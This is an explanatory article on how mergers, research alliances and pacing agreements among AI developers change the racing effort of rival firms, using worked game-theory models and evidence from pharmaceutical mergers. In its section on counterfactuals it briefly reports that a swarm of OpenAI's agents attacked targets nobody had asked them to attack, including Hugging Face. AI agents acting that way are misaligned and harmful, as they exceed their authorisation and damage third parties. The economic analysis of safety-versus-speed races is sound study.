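# How alliances and mergers among AI developers affect the effort of firms outside them

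## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the leading companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, as Yeni Safak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. The question is how firms outside such a group would change their own effort in response.

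The other firms vary widely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded within days that each developer should slow down when its own safety work calls for it, without waiting for an industry pact, according to Mathur (2026) in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Chinese developers and the small companies that build custom models took no part in the exchange. Any of these firms could treat the leaders' restraint as an opportunity to speed up, slow down too, or not react. They face much the same choice when two developers merge or several pool their research, and they may respond differently each time.

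### Insiders, outsiders and racing effort

An alliance is any agreement to act jointly among firms that stay separately owned. Insiders are the firms that merge or join an alliance, and outsiders are the competing developers outside the merger or alliance. These labels apply to a particular deal, so one company can be an insider in a safety-testing alliance and an outsider to a merger at the same time.

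Racing effort is the money, computing power, staff and speed of release that a firm puts into getting ahead, as distinct from what it puts into safety. These four don't rise and fall together, as Anthropic's autumn illustrates. In the table below, the money, the delay and the pace of research come from an Associated Press report, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The staff moves come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and the release dates from a hostile commentary, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

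| Measure | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Raised $81 billion in its stock market listing | Up |
| Computing power | Put off pretraining its next model (the first and costliest stage of building one) from November to January; smaller research runs went on | Down for the largest run |
| Staff | Moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow | Down |
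| Speed of release | Released new models on 22 September and 9 November | No obvious slowing |
| Pace of capability research | About twice that of a year earlier on well-specified tasks, by the estimate of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems | Up |

A competitor counting Anthropic's releases would conclude that the company had carried on as before, while one that knew the date of its next big training run would conclude that it had slowed by at least six weeks. Both would be right about what they measured. Six weeks is a long time in this industry because, by Amodei's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Outsiders can respond only to what they can see or guess, so they may not respond at all to a real slowdown they can't observe.

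The share of a budget that goes to safety can also mislead, because it can rise while spending on everything else grows. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion, 5 per cent of it on safety, then doubles both its budget and the safety share. Safety spending quadruples from $0.5 billion to $2 billion, but spending on everything else still grows from $9.5 billion to $18 billion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of the AI race, likewise uses separate shares for research and safety. For its racing laboratories, it assumes shares of 50 per cent and 5 per cent respectively, for illustration.

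Safety and racing can even rise for the same reason. Amodei says that when job candidates tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this but adds that a company that sets an example on safety while competing at the frontier also draws others into the race.

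Effort is also different from progress, because some outsiders depend partly on the leaders' work. Fast following means advancing cheaply by copying or learning from the leaders' published work and released models. One method is distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier, based on public release dates, and estimates that without fast following they would be 13 or 14 months behind. The article acknowledges that evidence for this estimate is scarce. If it is roughly right, and American developers held back each finished model for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and could make less progress with the same effort.

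### Four kinds of deal

A merger puts two developers under one owner with one budget. An outsider then has one fewer competitor, but the merged firm may be a stronger one if the merger brings an efficiency gain, which is the extra result a merged firm or alliance gets from the same spending. For example, two companies that would each have run the same failed experiment can run it once after merging. A merger is also hard to undo, so an outsider has good reason to plan as if it were permanent.

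In joint capability research, the firms remain competitors but share the cost and results of making systems more capable. This category includes patent pools, whose members bundle their patents and license them together, to one another and often to outsiders. The effect on an outsider depends heavily on whether it can buy a licence or read the results. If it can, the alliance may save it money. Otherwise, the alliance only lowers its competitors' costs.

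Joint safety research is shared work on making AI systems safe, including shared tests, methods and incident reports. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) already listed collaboration on shared research and engineering problems among its strategies for getting companies to develop AI responsibly. For an outsider, such work mainly makes it easier to be careful, since adopting a published test takes little effort. Safety research is not sharply separate from capability research. Zuckerberg describes trust and alignment (getting a system to do what its users intend) as the capabilities that will set one product apart from another. If he is right, shared safety methods may also help an outsider sell more and race harder.

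In a pacing agreement, developers agree to advance capabilities more slowly than each would alone. Amodei states explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. A firm outside the agreement still faces the same number of competitors, and the agreement makes none of them stronger, but they advance more slowly than they would have without it.

American competition law treats the last two kinds very differently. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports the law firm Vinson & Elkins's view that joint safety testing and sharing information about threats are lawful, while a pact among rivals to produce less comes close to the core of what the law forbids. Whether the events of September 2026 amount to such a pact is in dispute. Four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, claiming that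 the public endorsements formed an illegal agreement (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The most concrete promise in Altman's reported reply was to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which is quite different from a limit on speed. An outsider deciding how to respond has to judge, as the court does, whether the developers made a deal or only share an opinion.

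### Best replies

In economics, a firm's best reply is the choice that serves it best given what its rivals are doing. An outside firm's response to a deal depends largely on how its best reply changes when its rivals change what they do.

Two firms' efforts are strategic substitutes if each firm's best reply to more effort by its rival is to make less effort itself, and strategic complements if its best reply is to make more. For example, two cafés on one street might each be deciding how late to stay open. If there are few evening customers, then when one café stays open late, the other does better to close at six, so their hours are strategic substitutes. If customers instead choose whichever café keeps the longer hours and go there all day, each café responds to an extra hour from the other by adding one of its own, so their hours are strategic complements. But once keeping up costs more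 than the customers are worth, the second café goes back to closing at six.

The same applies to two AI developers, one an insider and one an outsider. The table shows the outsider's payoff in two industries, using invented numbers.

| Outsider's choice | Insider goes fast | Insider slows |
|---|---|---|
| *Industry A:* go fast | 2 | 6 |
| *Industry A:* go slowly | 3 | 4 |
| *Industry B:* go fast | 3 | 5 |
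| *Industry B:* go slowly | 1 | 6 |

In industry A, the firms divide a market, and speed is expensive. When the insider goes fast, too few customers are left for the outsider to cover the cost of doing the same, so the outsider goes slowly and earns 3. When the insider slows down, more customers become available, and the outsider speeds up and earns 6. Effort is a strategic substitute, meaning that when one firm reduces its effort, the other increases its own.

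In industry B, a firm that falls far behind loses nearly everything, and rushing risks serious accidents. While the insider races, the outsider races too, because its payoff is 3 if it races and 1 if it slows down. When the insider slows down, the outsider has less reason to fear falling behind and does better to slow down too, so effort is a strategic complement in this industry.

People inside the industry often describe something like industry B. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. This is testimony about why firms keep going while others do, but it doesn't establish that they would stop if the others stopped. A model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn does reach that conclusion,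 under its own assumptions. According to the University of Chicago's summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a company that credibly commits to a slower, safer course should find its competitors slowing as well.

In another case, the outsider's best reply hardly changes. An outsider that keeps its old speed while the insiders slow down still gains ground on them, unless it was relying on their releases. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei concedes that the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down among themselves. How tight that limit is depends on how the lead is measured. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is about nine times the computing power, which a few months' delay would not wipe out.

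### How a deal reaches the firms outside it

A deal can change an outsider's best reply through six channels.

- With fewer rivals, each remaining firm has a better chance of winning and also less pressure to hurry.
- A stronger rival, strengthened by an efficiency gain, forces the outsider either to spend more to keep up or to settle for a smaller place in the market.
- Spillover, the share of one firm's research results that others obtain without paying for it, hands the outsider part of whatever the insiders learn.
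- Foreclosure means cutting outsiders off from an input they need, such as models, chips, data or patents.
- Shared danger gives the outsider a stake in everyone's caution, its own included, because one developer's disaster could ruin them all.
- A perceived threat can provoke an outsider that believes the deal is directed against it, whatever the insiders intended.

The last of these appeared within days of Amodei's essay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and to shut the country out of AI governance. A Chinese developer that believed this would have little reason to reduce its own effort in response to American restraint.

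It is hard to tell whether shared danger raises or lowers competing firms' effort. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where a disaster ends the profits of both competing firms, lasting joint restraint fails when the danger is low. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe, because the loss falls on them whoever causes it and the winner takes everything.

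Laws as well as contracts can cause foreclosure. When Amodei proposed mandatory audits and risk assessments in November, the White House adviser David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and small developers can't. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) contrasts this with safety advocates' view that smaller models also carry serious risks, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Both views could be right, since a rule could be justified and still push some outsiders out of the race.

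Most deals affect outsiders' effort through several channels at once, often in opposite directions. A merger might discourage an outsider by creating a stronger rival but encourage it by removing another. Predicting the overall effect therefore requires estimating how large the effect of each channel is.

### Compared with what?

The effect of a deal on an outsider is the difference between what the outsider did after the deal and what it would have done without it. The second quantity always has to be estimated, because it can't be observed. Suppose an outsider released four models in the year before a deal and six in the year after. If it would have released seven without the deal, the deal slowed it down, even though it released more models than the year before.

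In AI the gap between the two comparisons can be very wide. If METR's estimate for Anthropic roughly holds across the industry, research is getting faster everywhere, partly because AI systems now help with it, so almost any outsider will look faster after almost any deal. Other events can also make it look as if a deal slowed outsiders down. Amodei made his proposal partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. A developer that grew more cautious that autumn may have been responding to the attack rather than to the September endorsements. Meta had also delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. An observer could easily credit the endorsements for that delay, but Zuckerberg says Meta made the decision alone.

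The analysis therefore follows a fixed order. The first step is to describe the deal, including who is in it, what they share or give up, and what an outsider can see. The second is to predict its effect by identifying the channels it opens and whether effort is a substitute or a complement for the outsider. The third is to compare that prediction with the record of similar deals, in AI and in older industries. The last is to measure the effect against an estimate of what would have happened without the deal.

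The terms of the deal come last because they are the part somebody can still change. They set who may join, what the insiders publish, who checks on them and when the arrangement ends. Anthropic's six-week delay shows why the ending matters. The company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, so a competitor cannot tell whether it has six weeks or six months to catch up.

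## Predicting how outsiders respond to a merger

Economists have built several small models to predict whether a merger makes outsiders speed up or slow down. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions, which an observer can compare with the industry in question.

### The merger paradox

The oldest result concerns firms that choose how much to produce. In the version that goes back to Augustin Cournot in 1838, all firms sell the same product, the price falls as total output rises, and each firm picks the output that earns it the most given what the others produce. If the price is 120 minus total output and production costs nothing, a firm's best reply is to produce half the difference between 120 and the others' total output. For example, if the others produce 80, it produces 20. With five firms, each produces 20, the price is 20, and each earns 400.

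Now two of the five firms merge. If the three outsiders stayed at 20 each, the merged firm would do best to cut the pair's output from 40 to 30, because a smaller output raises the price of everything it sells. It would earn 900, up from the pair's 800. But the higher price makes it worthwhile for the outsiders to produce more, and the industry settles at a price of 24, with each of the four firms producing 24. Each outsider's profit rises from 400 to 576. The merged firm also earns 576, which is 224 less than its two halves earned separately.

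*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) drew attention to this result, which economists call the merger paradox. The working paper behind it, *Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980), shows that with a straight-line demand curve and constant unit costs, a merger of fewer than 80 per cent of the firms in an industry always lowers the merging firms' combined profit. In the five-firm example, a merger of four firms breaks even, with a combined profit of 1,600 before and after. A larger merger can lose more than a smaller one. In an industry of twelve, a merger of seven firms loses more than a merger of any smaller number. Outsiders always gain more than the insiders lose (528 against 224 in the five-firm example), so a firm would prefer its competitors to merge without it.

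In practice, pairs of firms often merge, so either the model leaves something out or many mergers are mistakes. Salant and colleagues allow for both, and for the possibility that executives foresee the losses and avoid those mergers. If executives do, the announcement of a two-firm merger is evidence that the insiders expect an efficiency gain or some other advantage. The evidence is weak because executives can be wrong, and the same paper cites historical work on early twentieth-century mergers that proved unprofitable.

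A merger makes outsiders hold back only if it makes additional effort by the merged firm cheaper or more productive. Savings on overheads can make a merger profitable without having this effect. Suppose the merger in the example also saved 300 by closing a duplicate headquarters. The merged firm would come out 76 ahead, but its best output would be the same as without the saving, so the outsiders would still expand to 24.

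### A contest for a prize

AI developers compete for a lead as well as for sales, so a contest model describes this competition better than a model of output. Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*, found that mergers in such markets can be profitable, depending on the number of contestants, the structure of the contest after the merger, and how much extra effort improves a contestant's chance of winning.

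The simplest case is the lottery contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if each unit of spending bought one ticket. If a firm spends x, its rivals together spend Y and the prize is V, its expected profit is

V·x/(x + Y) − x.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best reply, x = √(VY) − Y. When n equal firms all reply this way, each spends V(n−1)/n² and expects a profit of V/n².

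With a prize of 100 and five firms, each firm spends 16, total effort is 80, and each expects to earn 4. If two merge into one ordinary firm, each of the four remaining firms spends 18.75, so the outsiders increase their effort by about 17 per cent. Total effort still falls to 75, because the merged firm spends 18.75 where the pair spent 32. The pair's expected profit also falls, from 8 to 6.25. The merger paradox recurs here because the lottery contest is mathematically the same as a market in which firms choose output and customers always spend 100 in total. But when three firms become two, the merger is profitable even without an efficiency gain, raising the pair's expected profit from 22.2 to 25.

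The predicted response of outsiders changes if the merger brings an efficiency gain, so that the merged firm gets k units of effective effort from each unit it exerts, while every other firm gets one.

| Merger from five firms to four, prize 100 | Each outsider spends | Insiders spend | Total effective effort | Insiders' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 16 | 32 | 80 | 8 |
| After, no efficiency gain | 18.75 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
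| After, k = 1.06 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 76.1 | 8.0 |
| After, k = 1.33 | 16 | 24 | 80 | 16 |
| After, k = 2 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 85.7 | 32.7 |

The merger breaks even if it raises the insiders' effective effort per unit of spending by 6 per cent, but the gain must reach a third to stop outsiders from increasing their effort. Between those two figures, the merger is profitable and makes outsiders work harder. The insiders would gain a third if a quarter of their joint spending had gone on duplicated work and the merger eliminated all of it. They would then produce the same 32 units of effective effort with 24 units of spending, so an outsider would see no difference.

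The rule behind the table follows from the outsider's best reply. Writing X for the total effective effort of all firms, the condition for the outsider's best choice becomes

x = X − X²/V.

When X is more than half the prize, as it is throughout the table, this expression falls as X rises. An outsider in this contest therefore reduces its effort only if the merger raises total effective effort. For n equal firms, outsiders' effort stays the same if the merger's efficiency gain is k = (n−1)/(n−2), and falls if the gain is larger. This threshold is much higher in concentrated industries. It is 2 when three firms become two, 1.33 when five become four, and 1.125 when ten become nine.

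The rule reverses for an outsider that already makes more than half of all the effective effort. Such a firm spends to protect its lead, and it can spend less when its pursuers weaken. For example, with the same prize, a leader that gets four times as much effective effort from each unit of spending as either of two laggards spends 17.3. If the laggards merge without an efficiency gain, the leader cuts its spending to 16. If the merger doubles what the laggards get from each unit, the leader instead raises its spending to 22.2. A merger between two weaker developers could therefore lead the front-runner to increase its effort and the other outsiders to reduce theirs.

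All these figures assume that the firms choose their effort at the same time. In the five-to-four example, a merged firm that could commit itself first, perhaps by signing public, binding contracts for computing power, would choose an effort of 41.7. Each outsider would then do best to cut its effort from 16 to 13.9, and the merging firms' combined profit would rise slightly, from 8 to 8.3, even without an efficiency gain. Salant and colleagues note a similar result for output: a merged firm that takes its rivals' reactions into account never loses by merging. A firm that publicly announces an expansion after a merger may be trying to make outsiders cut back, so they have to judge whether its announcements are binding.

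Finally, outsiders' response can depend on whether the merged firm closes a laboratory. In the lottery contest, closing one makes no difference, because only total effort counts. Huck, Konrad and Müller's *Merger and collusion in contests* shows that, in general, the firm's decision depends on whether extra effort behind one product brings rising or falling returns. Suppose each laboratory's weight in the contest is the square root of its spending, so that returns fall quickly. The merged firm then does far better to keep both laboratories open. Each outsider raises its spending from 8 to about 8.4, compared with 9.4 if one laboratory had closed. Outsiders therefore have less room to expand when the merged firm keeps two separate research teams than the number of firms implies.

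### Whether the bill stops when somebody wins

Models predict different responses partly because they make different assumptions about how firms pay for research. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the prize, the timing of discovery is random, and each firm pays for all its research at the start. Each firm invests less as the number of firms rises, which implies that a merger makes each remaining firm invest more, as in the lottery contest.

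In Lee and Wilde's (1980) reformulation of *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms pay as they go and stop paying when any firm wins. This change reverses the original result, so more rivals make each firm try harder and a merger makes the outsiders ease off.

In their model, x is the firm's rate of success (a rate of 0.5 means that, left alone, the firm would succeed after two years on average), c(x) is what it costs per year to keep up that rate, a is the combined rate of success of all its rivals, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future. Leaving aside any entry fee, the firm's expected payoff is

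W = (xV − c(x))/(r + x + a).

The numerator is expected winnings per year minus spending per year. Dividing by r + x + a converts this into a total that accounts for both the spending and the chance of winning ending once someone succeeds.

The firm's best speed x satisfies c′(x) = V − W, where c′(x) is the marginal cost of speed, V is the value of winning, and W is the value to the firm of still being in the race. Winning ends the race, so the firm gains V but loses W. With more rivals, W is smaller because one of them will probably win soon, so the firm speeds up. A merger that leaves fewer rivals raises W, and the firm slows down.

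In this example, V = 100, c(x) = 50x² and r = 0.1. A merger that reduces the number of firms from five to four raises W from 10.8 to 13.8 and lowers each firm's rate from about 0.89 to 0.86. Each outsider's yearly spending falls by nearly 7 per cent, from 39.7 to 37.1. With nothing else changed, if the firms paid the same 50x² once, at the start, as in Loury's race, the merger would instead raise each outsider's rate from about 0.39 to 0.42.

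The pay-as-you-go result depends on the assumption that the merged firm runs one ordinary laboratory. If it keeps both, the outsiders barely slow down, from 0.892 to 0.886, and the merger is profitable without any efficiency gain. If the merger also halves the cost of running each laboratory at a given rate, the outsiders speed up to 0.91. An efficiency gain therefore has the opposite effect to the one it has in the lottery contest. A stronger competitor makes an outsider speed up when costs end with the race, but usually discourages it when firms pay in advance.

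A data centre fits Loury's case only in part. The developer commits the money years ahead, but if a competitor wins the race, it can still use the building to serve customers or train the next model, or lease it out. Only the part of the cost that depends on winning is sunk. Wages, electricity and short-term rentals of computing power look like Lee and Wilde's case. But a developer with a five-year contract that obliges it to pay whether or not it uses the computing power has a sunk cost, even if it pays monthly. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a developer can still hold back a large training run at short notice, although it may go on paying for the machines.

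An outsider probably faces both kinds of cost at different times. In the months after a merger, its data centres are already built, but it can still change how many experiments it runs and how many people work on them. Lee and Wilde's logic applies to those decisions and suggests a slight reduction in effort. Loury's logic applies when the outsider next decides how much capacity to build, and suggests it will build more. An outsider might therefore run fewer experiments in the first year after a merger and order more chips in the second. This is only a guess from combining two simple models, but it is a reason to track running costs and construction separately.

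Both models also assume a single prize and a race that ends. An AI developer that loses one round usually enters the next with most of its staff and machines intact, so its running costs continue after a competitor releases a better model. This makes the pay-as-you-go result less convincing for ordinary product releases than for a race to one decisive system. A merger may also have no effect. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, describe conditions under which the amount of research in a market doesn't depend on how many firms share it.

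### When haste can cause a disaster

In the models so far, racing costs only money. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) let developers gain speed by giving up safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes them as arguing that competitive pressure will "inevitably force players" to erode safety standards.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a merger affects such a race. Each developer has a random ability between 0 and 2 and, before learning it, chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its progress is its ability minus its safety level, and the developer with the most progress wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each developer cares only about winning without a disaster.

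When a developer raises its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning falls by half a point, however many rivals it has. The extra safety helps only if the developer wins, which happens one time in five with five equal developers and one time in four with four. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 2/n, where n is the number of developers. With five developers, each chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If a merger leaves four, each chooses 0.5 and the chance falls to 50 per cent. The outsiders race less after the merger because each is more likely to be the winner, whose safety level determines the chance of disaster.

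If the merged firm keeps both research teams, an outsider faces as many rival attempts as before, so this direct effect disappears but an indirect one remains. The merged firm wins more often than an ordinary developer, so it bears more of the risk it creates and chooses more safety. This slows its progress, which lets the outsiders choose more safety too.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more and smaller firms, a larger share goes to speed. Total speed rises, and so does the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Consolidation can therefore improve outcomes, but only in some environments.

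The abstract of a seminar on an earlier version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) describes two opposing effects of adding competitors. Extra competitors reduce each firm's influence on who wins and shrink its resources, which weakens its incentive to race. But they also make each firm less likely to win, and a firm bears the added risk of its own haste only if it wins, which partly restores the incentive. Because the second effect is smaller, a fall in the number of firms could give each remaining firm more reason to race, even as total speed drops.

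The share of its resources that an outsider devotes to speed can therefore fall while the amount it spends on speed rises, or the reverse. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the model's economists work, reports that each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter. The table uses made-up shares and a pool of 100 to show how a merger might affect an outsider.

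| | Resources of each outsider | Share spent on speed | Spent on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal firms | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Four equal firms | 25 | 50% | 12.5 |
| Two of the five merge and keep their 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Comparing five equal firms with four equal firms that have the same total resources assumes that each outsider gains a quarter more resources. In an actual merger, outsiders gain resources only if the merged firm lets go of staff and chips that they can then hire and buy. If it keeps them, the outsiders' resources don't change, so devoting a smaller share to speed means less racing. The outsiders' response therefore depends on whether the merged firm plans to cut its combined research budget and whether the outsiders are short of the staff and chips it would release.

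How outsiders would use extra resources also depends on how many firms are left. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in UChicago Harris's account, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical size. According to the school's account, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. If a merger takes an industry below the critical size, the chips and engineers it releases could therefore improve safety instead of reducing it. Nobody knows the critical size for the actual industry, and calculating it from the model would require estimates of the prize and of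 the damage.

These results shouldn't be applied unchanged to outsiders in other countries. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita point out that competing countries have an additional motive for racing, which is to stop a rival from winning. A Chinese developer with government backing might see a merger of two American companies mainly as a sign of American strength, and speed up regardless of how the merger affected its commercial prospects.

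Some outsiders aren't racing to deploy. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. They find that competition can cause premature deployment when being first brings an advantage, and more readily when the firms' technologies are similar. But competition can also cause firms to hold back so that others try the technology first and reveal its dangers. A merger between two pioneers affects such a cautious outsider mainly by changing how soon another firm tests the technology.

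All of these safety models leave out two important features of the real situation, watching rivals and coordinating over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that neither arises in a static race like Armstrong and colleagues'. Both matter more for agreements to slow down than for mergers, which a competitor will almost certainly notice.

### Competition on price

A discovery earns less when other firms have made one too, because successful firms undercut each other's prices. Treating the prize as fixed in size is therefore only a convenient simplification. Economists argued about this effect in the late 2010s, when they disagreed over whether mergers reduce innovation.

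Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017), in *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation*, concluded that merging firms cut their research effort, outsiders increase theirs, and overall innovation tends to fall. An example with three firms shows why. Each firm invests for a chance of developing a new product. It earns 100 if it alone succeeds, 30 if one competitor also succeeds, and 10 if both do. A probability x of success costs 50x². Before any merger, each firm invests enough to have a probability of about 0.46.

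Two of the three firms merge and keep both laboratories. If one laboratory succeeds, a success in the other earns the merged firm nothing more, because it can already charge the full price for the product it has. The merged firm therefore cuts each laboratory's chance of success to 37 per cent, while the outsider raises its own to 57 per cent. The chance that at least one firm succeeds falls from 84 to 83 per cent.

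The outsider speeds up partly because the merged firm tries less hard, and partly because it now faces less price competition if it succeeds. Before the merger, a successful outsider risked a three-way price war that left it with 10. Now its worst outcome after succeeding is competing with one firm, for 30. This second reason would remain even if the merged firm tried as hard as before. If P is the merged firm's chance of at least one success, the outsider's best choice is 1 − 0.7P. The pair's chance before the merger was 0.71, and an outsider facing an unchanged 0.71 would choose about 0.50 instead of 0.46. The merged firm would have to raise P to 0.77 to keep the outsider at 0.46. In the lottery contest, an outsider facing unchanged effective effort did not change its own. With price competition it speeds up, so a larger efficiency gain is needed to discourage it.

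Motta and Tarantino (2021), in *The Effect of Horizontal Mergers, When Firms Compete in Prices and Investments*, studied firms that invest to cut their costs. Contrary to the claim that mergers encourage investment, they found that a merger without efficiency gains lowers total investment, though sufficiently strong gains can reverse this. When the merged firm raises its prices, some of its customers switch to outsiders, which then have more reason to invest. An outsider that grows from 100 customers to 120 saves 20% more for every dollar it cuts from the cost of serving each customer. For an AI developer, the equivalent investment would be in making models cheaper to run.

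Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation*, raised the main objection. In Federico and colleagues' model, the merged firm spreads its research evenly across its laboratories, but Denicolò and Polo argued that it may do better to concentrate on one and avoid duplicating work. Two laboratories, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, give a 75 per cent chance of at least one success. If spending the same money in one laboratory would give an 80 per cent chance, the merged firm should close the other, and the merger makes innovation more likely. By the formula above, the outsider then chooses 0.44 instead of 0.475. The dispute therefore depends on how quickly returns fall as a single laboratory grows.

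How outsiders respond to a merger between AI developers depends on the stage of the work. Large training runs favour concentrating resources, since two half-sized runs don't add up to one full-sized model. Exploratory research may not, because two teams with different ideas try a wider range of approaches than one team twice as large. A merger that pools computing power for one big model is therefore more likely to discourage outsiders than one that joins two research groups and leaves both as they were.

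A merger can also change what outsiders work on without changing how much they do. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2019) studied firms that divide their research between projects, and found that a merger reduces investment in the most profitable project and increases it in the alternative. If a merged developer moved people from coding assistants to scientific tools, an outsider might do the opposite to fill the gap. Its total spending would stay the same, but it would compete harder in coding assistants.

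### Which assumption gives which answer

The table lists the worked examples. Unless otherwise noted, the merger reduces five equal firms to four and brings no efficiency gain. The sizes of the effects depend on the chosen numbers and are not predictions about real firms, but studies of actual mergers can test the directions.

| Assumption | Change in each outsider | Racing effort |
|---|---|---|
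| Firms choose how much to produce | Output 20 to 24 | Up |
| Lottery contest | Spending 16 to 18.75 | Up |
| Lottery contest, merged firm gets 1.33 times as much per unit spent | Spending stays at 16 | None |
| Lottery contest, merged firm gets twice as much | Spending 16 to 12.2 | Down |
| Lottery contest, merged firm commits first | Spending 16 to 13.9 | Down |
| Lottery contest, two laggards merge behind a dominant outsider | Spending 17.3 to 16 | Down |
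| The same, but the merged laggard gets twice as much | Spending 17.3 to 22.2 | Up |
| Firms pay for research at the start, as in Loury | Success rate 0.39 to 0.42 | Up |
| Firms pay until somebody wins, as in Lee and Wilde | Success rate 0.89 to 0.86 | Down |
| The same, but the merged firm keeps both laboratories at half the cost | Success rate 0.89 to 0.91 | Up |
| Speed costs safety, and the merged firm runs one team | Safety level 0.4 to 0.5 | Down |
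| Fixed pool of resources, re-divided equally | Spending on speed 12 to 12.5 | Up |
| Fixed pool of resources, merged firm keeps its part | Spending on speed 12 to 10 | Down |
| Price competition after discovery, three firms to two | Chance of success 0.46 to 0.57 | Up |

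## What rivals did after past mergers

Most research on mergers and innovation tracks the merged firm but not its rivals. The few studies that do track rivals have conflicting results. The most detailed evidence shows that among European drug companies, rivals cut their own research after mergers, which is the opposite of what the simple output and contest models predict.

### European drug companies

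*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) examines mergers between competing pharmaceutical firms in Europe. After a merger, patenting and research spending fell substantially at both the merged firm and its rivals. An earlier version of the analysis covered 65 mergers (Haucap, 2017, *Merger Effects on Innovation*).

To identify the rivals, the economists used the European Commission's published merger reports, which define each market and the firms affected. They then compared the affected firms with similar firms unaffected by any merger. They judged similarity by a propensity score, the estimated probability that a merger would affect a firm, given its observable characteristics. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) reports that, relative to the comparison firms, patenting fell within four years by more than 40 per cent for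 merged firms and 25 per cent for their rivals. A rival's own patent count may therefore have fallen by less.

The decline came mainly in markets with heavy research spending, and in technology fields where the rival and both merging firms had held patents before the merger. Rivals therefore cut back mostly on work where they had competed with the merging firms.

Among the models in the previous section, Lee and Wilde's race fits this result best, because a firm that pays for research as it goes spends less when it has fewer rivals to beat. The lottery contest fits badly, because an ordinary outsider in that model cuts its effort only if the merger raises total effective effort, which is hard to reconcile with a 40 per cent fall in the merged firm's patents. But Lee and Wilde's model matches only the direction of the result, since outsiders' spending in the worked example fell by 7 per cent,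 much less than the measured drop in patents.

Haucap and colleagues explain the decline with their own models, in which firms do research partly to take customers from each other. A merger weakens that motive, and in a research-heavy industry this can outweigh the extra sales that outsiders gain. Outsiders also gain fewer sales when the firm that disappears was weak. By that logic, if a leading AI developer bought a struggling one, outsiders would have little reason to speed up.

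Other evidence suggests that competition softens after mergers. Stiebale and Szücs found that rivals of merging firms raised their markups (the gap between price and cost) compared with a matched group, especially in markets with few firms. Rivals' employment, sales and investment fell, while their profits rose. In the Cournot example, by contrast, outsiders respond to a merger by producing more.

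Filson, Olfati and Radoniqi, in *Evaluating Mergers in the Presence of Dynamic Competition Using Impacts on Rivals*, used share prices instead. The more a large pharmaceutical merger raised rivals' share prices, after adjusting for general market movements, the smaller the fraction of its sales the merged firm later tended to spend on research. Investors may have correctly expected competition to weaken across the industry.

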